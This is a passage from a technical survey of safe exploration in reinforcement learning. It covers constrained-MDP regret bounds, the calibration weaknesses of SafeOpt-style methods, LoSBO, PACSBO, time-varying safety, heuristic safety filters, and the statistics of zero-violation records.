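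*Primal-dual* algorithms, a popular family of methods, can behave like the first agent. They multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. They raise the weight when the policy exceeds the cost limit and lower it when the policy is under the limit. The weight tends to overshoot, so the agent swings between too much risk and too much caution. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) added a term that damps these swings and proved that the sum of excesses then grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

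Even the strictest standard limits only expected cost, so an agent can meet it and still have individual episodes whose cost far exceeds the budget.

### Starting from a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm that meets the strictest standard. The agent must know one *strictly safe* policy, whose expected cost b₀ is below the budget, and it must know b₀. This policy plays the same role as a seed set. For many systems it could simply be to do nothing. In each episode, the algorithm works as follows:

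1. It estimates the transitions, rewards and costs from the data so far.
2. It adds a bonus to each reward estimate and a safety margin to each cost estimate. Both shrink as the agent gathers data on that state and action.
3. It computes a pessimistic cost for the known safe policy, using the raised cost estimates. If this is at least halfway between b₀ and b, the agent runs the safe policy again.
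4. Otherwise, it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most b and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

For example, let b be 10 and b₀ be 6. The agent repeats the safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below 8. Suppose it then has two other candidate policies, one with a pessimistic cost of 9.8 and an optimistic reward of 35, and the other with a pessimistic cost of 10.4 and an optimistic reward of 50. The agent runs the first. If the new data bring the second policy's pessimistic cost below 10, the agent can run it next.

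With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode violates the limit, and the regret is at most of order

(H³ / g) · √(S³ · A · K)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and g = b − b₀ the gap between the budget and the safe policy's cost. This leaves out constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with √K. The average loss per episode shrinks toward zero, but if the gap is half as large, the bound is twice as high.

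The gap between the safe policy's expected cost and the budget limits how often the agent can try something new. Suppose the budget is 10, the safe policy costs 6, and an untried policy could cost as much as 30. The agent cannot run the untried policy every time, but it can run it with probability q and the safe policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most 6(1 − q) + 30q, which is within the budget if q is at most 1/6. If the safe policy cost 9 instead of 6, q could be at most 1/21.

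Stradi and colleagues use this kind of random choice explicitly in their algorithm S-OPS. Because the random choice counts as part of the policy, the agent meets the standard of "no violation in any episode" even if it runs a policy with an expected cost of 30 in one episode out of six.

The need for a gap also rules out a budget of zero, because costs cannot be negative and so no policy could have an expected cost strictly below zero. A designer who gives a crash a cost of 1 must accept a positive limit on its probability. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could crash about 100 times in 10,000 episodes.

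Yu and colleagues later improved the leading term of the bound to (H^2.5 / g) · S · √(A · K). Earlier algorithms used wide safety margins because they allowed for the largest possible difference in later cost at every step. Yu and colleagues based the margins on how much the later cost actually varies. With 10-step episodes and 20 states, their leading term is about 14 times smaller than that of Liu and colleagues. Based on that term alone, the agent needs 200 times fewer episodes to reach the same average loss.

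### When no safe policy is known

Without a known safe policy, the agent has no basis for choosing its first policy, so it can't guarantee zero violation. Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm for this case, in which the agent knows that a policy with expected cost b₀ exists, but not which one. The agent aims for an expected cost below the budget, by a margin that shrinks over time. The regret is still of order √K, and the total violation stays below a constant however many episodes there are.

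That guarantee is weaker than it sounds because episodes below the cost limit can offset violations in others, and the constant can be enormous. For 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and a gap of 5, its main factor is about 128 million, excluding logarithms. Since a ten-step episode can cost at most 10, this would permit more than 12 million episodes at the highest possible cost.

Stradi and colleagues removed the cancelling. Their agent first searches for a strictly safe policy, breaking the limit if necessary, and then runs S-OPS with the policy it found, which keeps the sum of excesses below a constant. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) also keep this sum nearly constant. They also prove that the agent's latest policy approaches the best one, while many earlier guarantees show this only for an average of all its policies.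 But their regret bound grows like K^(5/6). For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, while √K is 1,000.

### The price of safety in regret

A known safe policy may be far more expensive than the safest one available. Let g* be the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, present an algorithm that starts from a policy with the small gap g and first looks for one with a gap of at least g*/2. It mixes each candidate with the known policy, so no episode violates the limit during the search. It then uses the new policy as its starting point for earning reward. Leaving out the dependence on states, actions and steps, the regret is of order

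√K / g* + 1 / (g · g*)

With a million episodes, g = 0.01 and g* = 0.1, this comes to 11,000. A bound of √K / g would be 100,000, and √K alone is 1,000.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can do better in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Suppose an attractive action's expected cost is either exactly at the budget or 1/√K above it. The agent cannot reliably tell these cases apart within K episodes, so it must stay safe in both. To offset a possible excess of 1/√K, it has to choose a safer action, with a gap of g*, with probability of about 1/(g*√K). In the example, that is 1% of a million episodes, or 10,000. If the attractive action was within the budget all along, the agent has given up reward unnecessarily in all of them.

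### The price in samples

Safety requires far fewer extra samples if the agent may break the limit while it learns. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) finds that constraints increase the number of samples only by a logarithmic factor over the best known bounds for learning without them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) finds that learning with one constraint takes no more samples than learning without it, up to logarithmic factors, if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε. If the final policy must stay within the budget, the number of episodes rises by a factor of H²/g*², which is 25 for H = 10 steps and g* = 2.

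*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) makes a bolder claim in its title. In *reward-free* learning, the agent explores without any reward and must later plan well for whatever reward it receives, with no further data. Among policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget, the paper's algorithm, SWEET, picks the one with the most uncertain outcomes. It runs this policy, updates its model and repeats until even the most uncertain permitted policy is predictable enough. SWEET resembles SafeMDP, but it selects whole policies instead of states.

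SWEET satisfies the limit in every episode with high probability. In an MDP with finitely many states, the number of episodes is of order

(H · S² · A / g*²) · (1/ε² + 1/g²)

where ε is the permitted loss in the later task, and Huang and colleagues scale rewards and costs so that neither can total more than 1 per episode. Without safety, the best comparable bound is H · S² · A / ε². The two grow in the same way with the size of the problem and the required accuracy, which is what "nearly no additional" means. But if g* is 0.1, the safe version needs at least 100 times as many episodes. If the later task also has a different safety limit, the bound has another such factor.

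The agent even learns about policies that exceed the budget, because it can mix a little of each one with the known safe policy. If it can predict the results of every permitted mixture very accurately, it can also predict the results of the over-budget policies fairly well.

This is consistent with the finding that an agent that tries everything will destroy itself when harm is permanent, because SWEET assumes that every episode begins in the same state, which undoes any harm from the last one. Suppose driving over a ledge has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.1 per episode. The agent may drive over the ledge in one episode out of ten, so it can collect 1,000 records of the fall in about 10,000 episodes. This is harmless in a simulator and may be acceptable in a factory with plenty of spare robots, but a single rover on Mars would not survive the first fall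 to start another episode.

### A limit at every step

To rule out even rare disasters, the limit must apply to every state the agent enters. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) therefore adds up the excess cost at each step, without letting steps below the limit offset steps above it. It also works backward from the unsafe states to find states where every action has some chance of leading to danger, which a safe policy must avoid too.

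Their agent assumes that a safe policy exists but doesn't need to know one. It starts by treating every state as safe, the opposite of SafeMDP, and learns which states are unsafe by entering them. Over T steps, the total excess grows at most like √(S · T), and Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the total stays below a constant. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) extends the approach to costs that also depend on the action, and it also allows some violations during exploration.

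In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm never exceeds its cost limit during learning, whether the limit covers a whole episode or a single step. One version of the algorithm explores safely once and can then plan for any weighting of several goals, such as speed and energy use. It again needs a known strictly safe policy. The single-step limit is also on expected cost, so a limit of 0.1 still allows a 10% chance of an accident with a cost of 1.

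## When the confidence bounds are wrong

An agent that certifies a state as safe when its lower confidence bound is above the threshold can certify an unsafe state if that bound is wrong. Confidence bounds are *calibrated* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, they contain the true safety function in every state and after every measurement. The safety proofs for SafeOpt, SafeMDP and their successors derive calibration from assumptions about the function and the noise.

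The probability here comes from the measurement noise. The terrain is fixed, so the bounds must hold for the one function the agent faces. A method that is safe on most functions can still be unsafe on that one.

### What calibration requires

The kernel must generate a family of functions that includes r. This family consists of weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps and the limits of those sums.

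The agent also needs a limit B on the function's *norm*, which measures how complex the function is by that kernel's standard. If r is a sum of bumps with heights aᵢ centered on states sᵢ, then

‖r‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

With k(s, s) = 1, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3, and ten such bumps too far apart to overlap have norm 3√10, or about 9.5.

The norm also depends heavily on the kernel, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) show in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function sin(2πx) has norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three increasingly smooth kernels. The function |x|, which has a single kink, has a norm of 1.5 under the first kernel and an infinite norm under the other two.

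Under the usual noise model, extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with known variance. The function must also stay the same during exploration, because the agent treats old and new readings as equally valid.

### A limit that nobody can supply

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that the norm limit is the weak point. It reviews the known mathematical expressions for the norm and finds none that turns practical knowledge into a number. One expression treats the norm as a kind of energy that counts fast oscillations more than slow ones. This helps explain why a jagged function has a high norm, but an engineer could not use it to tell whether a particular robot's norm is 5 or 50. Other expressions approximate the norm from the function's values at finitely many points, but only from below. *Safety in safe Bayesian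 optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) repeats the criticism for control engineers. A trial phase can't be used to find the right number either, because the agent has to be safe from its first trial.

According to the 2024 paper, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt that its authors knew of used a heuristic instead, often a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. They tested the effect on calibration with 100 random functions of norm 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether the function stayed within 2 standard deviations of the Gaussian process's mean everywhere. On average, it failed to do so in 27% of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. Such failures are unsurprising because, if k(s, s) = 1, a function can be as far from zero as its norm. A function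 of norm 10 could therefore reach 10 where an agent with no readings nearby has an interval from −2 to 2.

A broken bound does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They set each threshold slightly below the function's average value, and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they had measured. Each version ran 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 measurements per run. One version used a fixed multiplier of 2. Three others used a valid formula,

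B + (R/σ) · √(2I + 2 ln(1/δ))

where R is the size of the noise, σ the noise level assumed in the Gaussian process, and I the information that the readings so far have provided. The permitted failure probability δ was 1%. In the table, "performance" is 0% for an option at the threshold and 100% for the best option. The last row is for LoSBO, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
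|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs across functions was below the permitted 1%, even though B was only a quarter of the true norm. But on one function, more than one run in eight was unsafe. A user who looked only at the average would have missed this.

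With the correct B, there were no violations in a million runs, but nearly a third of the runs never got started. The multiplier is always larger than B, so these intervals extend more than 10 standard deviations each way. Doubling B to be careful stops exploration in two runs out of three. Nobody knows the typical norm for a given machine, so users can't tell which values of B are careful.

An error in the kernel can be just as harmful. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, they counted unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs. They also report a rate of 9.43% for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the overall rate, but both are far above 1%. Using the wrong type of kernel with the correct length scale made little difference to performance.

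All these functions were artificial, and the experimenters chose their norm. The results show that a fixed multiplier can fail badly, but not how often it fails on real machines. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that versions with fixed multipliers have worked well in practice, as in the 2015 drone experiment.

### Relying on a slope limit and a noise limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, certifies options without using the Gaussian process. Suppose the agent reads a value y in state s, and the noise is never larger than E. Then r(s) is at least y − E, and the agent can certify another state s′ if

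y − E − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

In the earlier row of one-meter squares, with a reading of 1.0, E = 0.1, L = 1 per meter and h = −0.5, this certifies everything within 1.4 meters. The Gaussian process still helps choose which certified option to test next, so a bad kernel can slow exploration but not make it less safe. If L and E are correct, the agent never makes an unsafe trial, so the guarantee needs no δ.

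Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true noise limit in their experiments to avoid false alarms. A low reading can make a barely safe option look unsafe and cause an expensive emergency stop. The larger E keeps the agent away from such options.

There is no proof that LoSBO explores completely. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they never observed this. LoSBO did best in the table, but it had correct values of L and E in those runs, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when L is too low.

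LoSBO therefore still relies on an unverifiable assumption, now about L and E instead of B. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object that L and E are usually unknown too. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls finding a limit on L "not trivial", but it also cites an application of the method to tuning a car's steering controller. The defense of LoSBO is that L and E have a physical meaning. An engineer may be able to use physics or a detailed simulation to work out how fast performance can change when a setting changes, and another engineer can check the calculation.

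This is an improvement, but it doesn't help much near a point where a system becomes unstable. Suppose a controller multiplies an error by some factor at every step. After 100,000 steps, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if the factor is 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if it is 1.0001. A valid L would have to be large enough to allow for this jump, which would leave the agent hardly anywhere to explore.

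The noise limit E can also fail, since normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If E is three standard deviations, there is about a 49% chance that at least one of 500 readings is too high by more than E.

### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO still uses the norm but estimates it during exploration. The norm of the Gaussian process's mean is easy to calculate, but it tends to start too low and rise toward the true norm as readings accumulate. PACSBO therefore feeds this norm and the density of the readings into a neural network trained on artificial functions to predict the true norm.

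The algorithm then checks the prediction against random functions that fit the readings so far. The prediction must be at least the average norm of these functions, plus a margin because their number is finite. If the prediction is too low, the algorithm generates more random functions. If the prediction is still too low at a set maximum number of functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor, and the theorem no longer applies. In one set of examples with a true norm of 1, this minimum was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

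The theorem guarantees that a prediction that passes the check is high enough with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the true norm is no higher than the expected norm of the random functions. The guarantee depends almost entirely on this assumption, because the theorem covers only the small error from using a finite number of random functions. With 5,000 functions whose norms span a range of 10, and δ = 0.1, the margin for that error is about 0.17. Tokmak and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very high and there are few readings. An agent always has few readings at the start, when it most needs a reliable limit. They also did not prove that the agent stays safe, leaving that to later work.

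Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) supplied one in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. Their algorithm ranks 1,000 random functions by norm, discards slightly fewer than 80 of the highest, and takes the highest norm that remains. The neural network can only raise this value. With the settings in their experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that a run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which would permit roughly one unsafe run in nine.

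The new proof assumes that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the artificial functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this implies a "sampling oracle" for nature's functions, and that the method is essentially Bayesian. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice, well within the permitted 10%. But they had built those functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the test is little evidence of how the estimate would perform on functions from real machines.

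The 2025 algorithm still depends on an assumption, but about a recipe for generating functions rather than a single number. New readings can correct a poor starting estimate, whereas SafeOpt never updates its guess. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around each reading, because many functions are smooth where a system is safe and abrupt where it is not. It improved the controllers of six simulated systems without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often broke the limit when its guess was low and mostly explored very little when its guess was high. The 2025 algorithm also tuned a real pendulum's controller safely in 30 trials.

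In May 2026, Fiedler and Tokmak published a method with Wenzel for estimating the norm. Finite data generally give only a lower limit on the norm, because the true function may vary in complicated ways between the readings. Wenzel and colleagues therefore take exact readings on finer and finer grids and calculate the lowest norm of any function that passes through them. If the true function is smooth enough, this value approaches the true norm at a rate that follows a known law, so they fit a curve to the values and extrapolate. A second version is meant to give an upper limit. For sin(2πx) under the smoothest of the three kernels, the two versions give 64.73 and 65.03, and the true norm is 64.69. The upper limit was at or above the true norm in every case where the true norm was known except one, where it was about 0.002% too low.

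Reaching this accuracy took up to 513 readings in one dimension and 6,561 in two. The readings must be free of noise and cover the whole range, including any unsafe parts, so an agent that could take them would not need to explore safely. The method suits tasks such as replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation, because a computer can evaluate the original controller anywhere without risk. Wenzel and colleagues describe the extrapolation from finitely many readings as heuristic to some extent.

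### Simulating the noise

The December 2025 scenario method deals with the noise model by taking the largest of many simulated errors as the limit for each reading. With one unknown function and Tokmak and colleagues' settings, the first reading requires 71 simulated errors and the 200th requires 171. Each limit has a probability of up to 0.1 of being too low. Because the confidence interval depends on all the limits together, a single error above its limit usually does little harm.

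This approach is useful for sensors such as radar, whose occasional large errors break the usual assumption. But the simulation must reproduce those errors, and a user who has never seen the rarest ones may leave them out. The method still assumes a known norm, which Tokmak and colleagues set to 1 in all their experiments.

The comparison with the usual intervals does not isolate the effect of rare large errors, because the usual method was also given a noise estimate that was far too low. It assumed a noise size of 0.00001, but for a setting of 0.5 the simulated noise had a standard deviation of about 0.11. Any method would probably fail with an estimate that far off.

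### When a certificate expires

Near the Moon's poles, the light can change drastically over time, so a solar-powered rover that is safe in a sunny square may lose power there later. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) designed ST-SafeMDP for this case in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*. Its Gaussian process is *spatio-temporal*, meaning that its kernel compares times as well as places, so the agent learns more from a recent reading than from an old one.

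The Lipschitz test also gets a term for time. If a reading at time t′ gives state s′ a lower bound l, the agent can certify state s at a later time t if

l − Lₛ · d(s, s′) − Lₜ · (t − t′) ≥ h

where Lₛ limits the change per unit of distance and Lₜ the change per time step. Suppose l is 0.5 above the threshold and Lₜ is 0.1. The certificate for s′ then expires after five steps unless the agent takes a new reading. With Lₛ = 0.2, the certificate for a neighbor one unit away expires after three.

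This undermines returnability in SafeMDP, because the squares the rover came from may no longer be safe, and staying where it is may not be safe either. ST-SafeMDP therefore lets the rover enter a square only if it can then move to a square that the existing data show will still be safe one step later. This check covers only the next move, so shadows could still surround the rover later.

Wachi and colleagues tested ST-SafeMDP in 100 random worlds of 20 by 20 squares. It never failed, while a version that ignored time failed in 36 worlds. Every state that ST-SafeMDP classified as safe was safe, but it found only 43% of the safe states. The researchers also simulated a rover on a square kilometer near the lunar south pole, using real images. ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions there, while the version that ignored time took 17.

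The lunar test used only five images to cover about 15 days. Wachi and colleagues filled the gaps by blending each image into the next, which makes the light change more smoothly than it would when the edge of a real shadow passes. They explicitly exclude hazards that appear suddenly between two steps. The theorem again requires a limit on the norm of a function, which now depends on both place and time, and the experiments again used a fixed β of 2 instead of the value in the proof.

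When the agent does not have to travel, a simpler approach is possible. In *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) widen every old confidence interval at each step by the most that the function could have changed, then combine the widened interval with the new one. The certified set can shrink, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops. For a gas compressor, one of their test cases, someone must have decided beforehand what the machine does when the algorithm stops. Their guarantee also needs limits on the norm and rate of change. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025), which uses a spatio-temporal kernel to tune several agents' controllers, assumes a known norm limit for every agent at every iteration.

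### What a user has to defend

All of these methods need an assumption that the agent cannot check itself and a seed set that is safe when exploration starts. What else a user has to justify depends on the method.

| Method | What the user must justify |
|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a valid multiplier | The kernel, B, L and the size of the noise |
| LoSBO | L and the largest possible noise |
| PACSBO and its 2025 successor | The kernel, the size of the noise, and that the real function resembles the random ones |
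| Scenario method | The kernel, the norm and the noise simulation |
| ST-SafeMDP | The kernel, B, the size of the noise, and limits on change over distance and time |

The justification has to come from outside the exploration data, because those data can refute an assumption but not confirm it. For example, if L is 1 per meter and E is 0.1, two readings taken one meter apart can differ by at most 1.2. A larger difference proves that L or E is too low. Programming the agent to stop when it finds such a difference is worthwhile, but it may find one only after an unsafe trial. Even if it never finds one, L may still be too low for places the agent has not yet visited.

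Physical calculations, detailed simulations and records from similar machines can support a value of L or E, but it is much harder to name evidence for a particular value of B. LoSBO is therefore the easiest of these methods to defend when a single failure would be unacceptable, even though it has no proof of complete exploration.

The user must also be able to show that the software uses the theorem's multiplier. If it uses a fixed 2 instead, the case for safety depends on past experience with similar systems, and the theorem's δ does not bound the risk.

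## Schemes without a proof of safety

An engineer may be able to justify a Lipschitz constant for a controller with two settings, but usually not for a neural network that steers a robot from camera images, because nobody knows the norm of the dynamics or how abruptly they can change. According to As and colleagues, methods that maintain an explicit safe set have worked well on real machines, but only for policies with a few parameters. Size is also a problem, since a standard simulated helicopter has 12 state variables and 4 controls, far too many to check on a grid.

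Schemes without a proof of safety rely on heuristics. Most combine an estimate of risk with an action the agent takes when that estimate is too high.

### A backup policy and a learned estimate of risk

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified gas turbine. Its operator wants high power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The agent can raise or lower the fuel level f by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. Each step multiplies the humming by roughly 2f, so it grows when f is above 0.5. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and a reward below −1 counts as damage.

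Damage can become unavoidable while the reward still looks good. With f = 0.9 and humming of 5, the reward is 2.3. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming rises to 8.5 and then to 13.6, and the reward falls to −4.7.

The agent therefore estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took an action and then followed a *backup policy*, a cautious policy meant to lead it back to familiar, safe states. It takes the action only if this estimate is acceptable. If it reaches an unknown state where it cannot pick a safe action, it switches to the backup policy. The plant's existing controller can serve as the backup policy, or the agent can learn a policy that maximizes the lowest future reward instead of the total. The agent explores in levels, trying every apparently safe action in the states of one level before moving on to the states those actions led to.

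In two simulated experiments, the agent caused no damage and gathered enough data to learn policies with average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, the best possible. One experiment used a backup policy learned from only 324 recorded steps. That policy was less safe than it could have been, so the agent rejected more actions and explored less.

The weak point is the risk estimate, which comes from fitting a curve to past data with no allowance for error. Hans and colleagues left open how large that error is. The backup policy also has to work in states the agent has never seen, where nobody has tested it.

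### Small changes to a safe routine

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) starts with a controller that is safe but performs poorly. The agent, PI-SRL, first records the actions the controller takes in the states it visits. A new state counts as known if it lies within a distance θ of a recorded one. In a known state, the agent repeats the recorded action with a little random noise, and in an unknown state the original controller takes over. If an episode's total reward is close to the best so far, the agent adds the new states to its memory and keeps the changed actions that did better than expected, which gradually shifts the known region toward better behavior.

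The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets the level of risk. In a simulated parking task with 10 runs of 500 attempts, σ = 0.0009 caused no collisions but improved little on the original controller. With σ = 0.09, the agent earned the most reward but averaged 78.8 collisions per run. With σ = 0.9, it collided far more often and earned less. García and Fernández suggest starting with a low σ and raising it until the policy is good or the damage is high, but on a real car this would mean crashing to find the right setting.

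The method also depends on conditions staying the same. When the random error in the simulated car's steering was tripled, the car kept colliding even with σ = 0. Setting θ too high is also dangerous, because the agent then treats unfamiliar states as known. Since the noise is random, it does not direct the agent to the states where it has most to learn.

### Correcting or vetoing single actions

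Some schemes do not change the learning algorithm but check each action just before the agent takes it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a "safety layer" that corrects actions using a linear model learned from past data. Suppose a server room is at 24°C with a limit of 27°C, and the model predicts that each unit of cooling removed adds 2°C. If the policy proposes removing 2 units, the layer reduces this to 1.5.

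The correction is quick to compute, but it is only as good as the linear model. Training that model also requires data from arbitrary actions, and someone has to ensure that collecting them is safe. According to As and colleagues, such filters work with any learning algorithm but can make exploration arbitrarily bad. If the filter wrongly blocks the way to a useful region, the agent may never get the data that would correct the filter.

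A *safety critic* is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts how likely an action is to lead to a violation now or later. The agent discards actions with a high predicted risk. This approach has produced strong results, some on real hardware, according to As and colleagues. But a critic learns to recognize danger mainly from examples of failure. García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with an older method that learns the probability of ending in failure. In a helicopter task, the older method needed about 3,000 episodes to learn its risk estimate. In a business simulation, the companies it managed went bankrupt too rarely for it to learn an estimate at all.

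*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two ways to check actions on simulated navigation tasks. A valid filter that simulates an action's consequences allowed no violations during training. A filter that relied on a learned, error-prone value function allowed some, though far fewer than occurred with the standard algorithms. If a reliable simulation is available, it is a better basis for blocking actions than a learned value function.

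### Disagreement among models

An *ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained on the same prediction task from different random initial weights. Their predictions tend to be closer together where data are plentiful, so their spread can serve as a proxy for model uncertainty.

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses this spread to decide when a cautious policy should take over. The cautious policy comes from a simulator or earlier data. Before each action, the agent adds up three numbers: the cost so far in this episode, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and a penalty proportional to the spread along that predicted path. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

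For example, suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 12 and the predicted further cost is 6. With a penalty of 5, the total is 23 and the agent goes ahead. With a penalty of 8, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over.

The agent plans in its learned model and receives a bonus where the model's predictions disagree, which steers it toward informative trajectories. A simulated trajectory ends wherever the cautious policy would step in, and the agent is then credited with only a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. This encourages the agent to find better routes that don't trigger a takeover.

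SOOPER's safety theorem requires calibrated uncertainty, which an ensemble is not guaranteed to provide. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If none of the data come from icy ground, every network may predict normal grip on ice, and the penalty there will be too small.

### Stopping before the violation

MASE is partway between a heuristic and a provably safe scheme. It was introduced in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), and gives the agent an emergency stop that ends the episode and returns it to the start. For each available action, the agent has an estimate μ of the safety cost and a margin Γ for the uncertainty in that estimate. It may take an action only if μ + Γ is within the current limit. If no action meets this condition, the agent uses the emergency stop before a safety violation occurs.

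The agent then receives a penalty for the action that led it there:

−c / Γ

Here c is a constant and Γ is the smallest margin among the actions available where the agent stopped. With c = 1, the penalty is −2 if Γ is 0.5 and −20 if Γ is 0.05. The agent is therefore penalized less for a stop caused mostly by ignorance than for a stop at a place it knows to be dangerous. As the agent learns more, it recalculates old penalties, so early false alarms do not permanently deter it.

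The safety theorem holds for any learning algorithm if the margins are calibrated. Wachi and colleagues show two ways to meet this condition. One assumes that costs and long-term rewards follow a generalized linear model of known features, and they prove that it is safe and eventually near-optimal. The other uses a Gaussian process, and they prove only that it is safe, given a known norm limit. The theorems do not cover the version used in their main experiments, which has a *deep* Gaussian process (several Gaussian processes stacked in layers) and a fixed penalty of −1.

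MASE committed no violations in two simulated navigation tasks, with five runs each. A rival method that ends an episode just after a violation earned similar rewards but broke the limit in most episodes. Stopping early therefore reduced rewards little compared with that method, although several less careful methods eventually earned more than MASE.

All the versions need a stop that works in every state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* calls this restrictive, because the action can in effect "stop time". A factory robot may have such a switch, but a helicopter in flight does not. Stops can also be frequent. MASE used its stop in 154 of 500 episodes on one task and 397 of 500 on the other, including 46 of the last 100 on the harder one. On a real robot, each stop could require someone to walk over and reset it.

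### Tests on a real car

Two recent tests used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tires. The car receives 60 commands a second, and delays in its motors and sensors make it hard to predict.

SOOPER started from a cautious policy trained in a simulator. In five training runs on the real car, it stayed within its cost budget throughout and ended with about twice the starting policy's reward. It also stayed within the budget on all five simulated tasks where it was compared with three other methods.

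Vignola and colleagues tested their ensemble method on the car in three runs, starting from recorded drives. The version that required a policy to be safe under every network stayed within its limit and improved on the starting policy. The version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs during training. This is the most direct evidence from hardware that it is worth accounting for disagreement between the networks, but it comes from very few runs.

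In both tests the limit applied to expected cost, so the car could touch a tire and still count as "safe". Vignola and colleagues measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, which means a light bump added little to it.

### Why violations during training matter

An agent that trains in a simulator can crash harmlessly, and engineers can test its final policy before anyone relies on it. An agent that learns on a real machine lacks these safeguards. Kim and colleagues describe the limit on its failures as a budget, which is often zero. Once the budget is used up, the algorithm has failed and cannot continue, however good its policy would have become.

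Reward alone doesn't show how often a method fails while it is learning. In the helicopter task, García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with an evolutionary method that had won a 2009 competition. The evolutionary method earned slightly more reward over 5,000 episodes, but it crashed far more often, and all its crashes came early in learning. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that its method's violations become much rarer late in training. That makes the final policy safer, but someone with only one robot could still lose it early in training.

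*SafeExplorer* (2026) aims to reduce falls during training, because falls damage robots and make experiments expensive. A recovery controller steps in when the robot leaves a hand-designed safe region. All tests so far have been in simulation. According to the paper, the controller can fail and does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

### What zero violations can show

If each trial has an independent probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the answer for large n is close to

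p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day would have about three failures a day. The table gives exact values.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
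| 100,000 | 0.003% |

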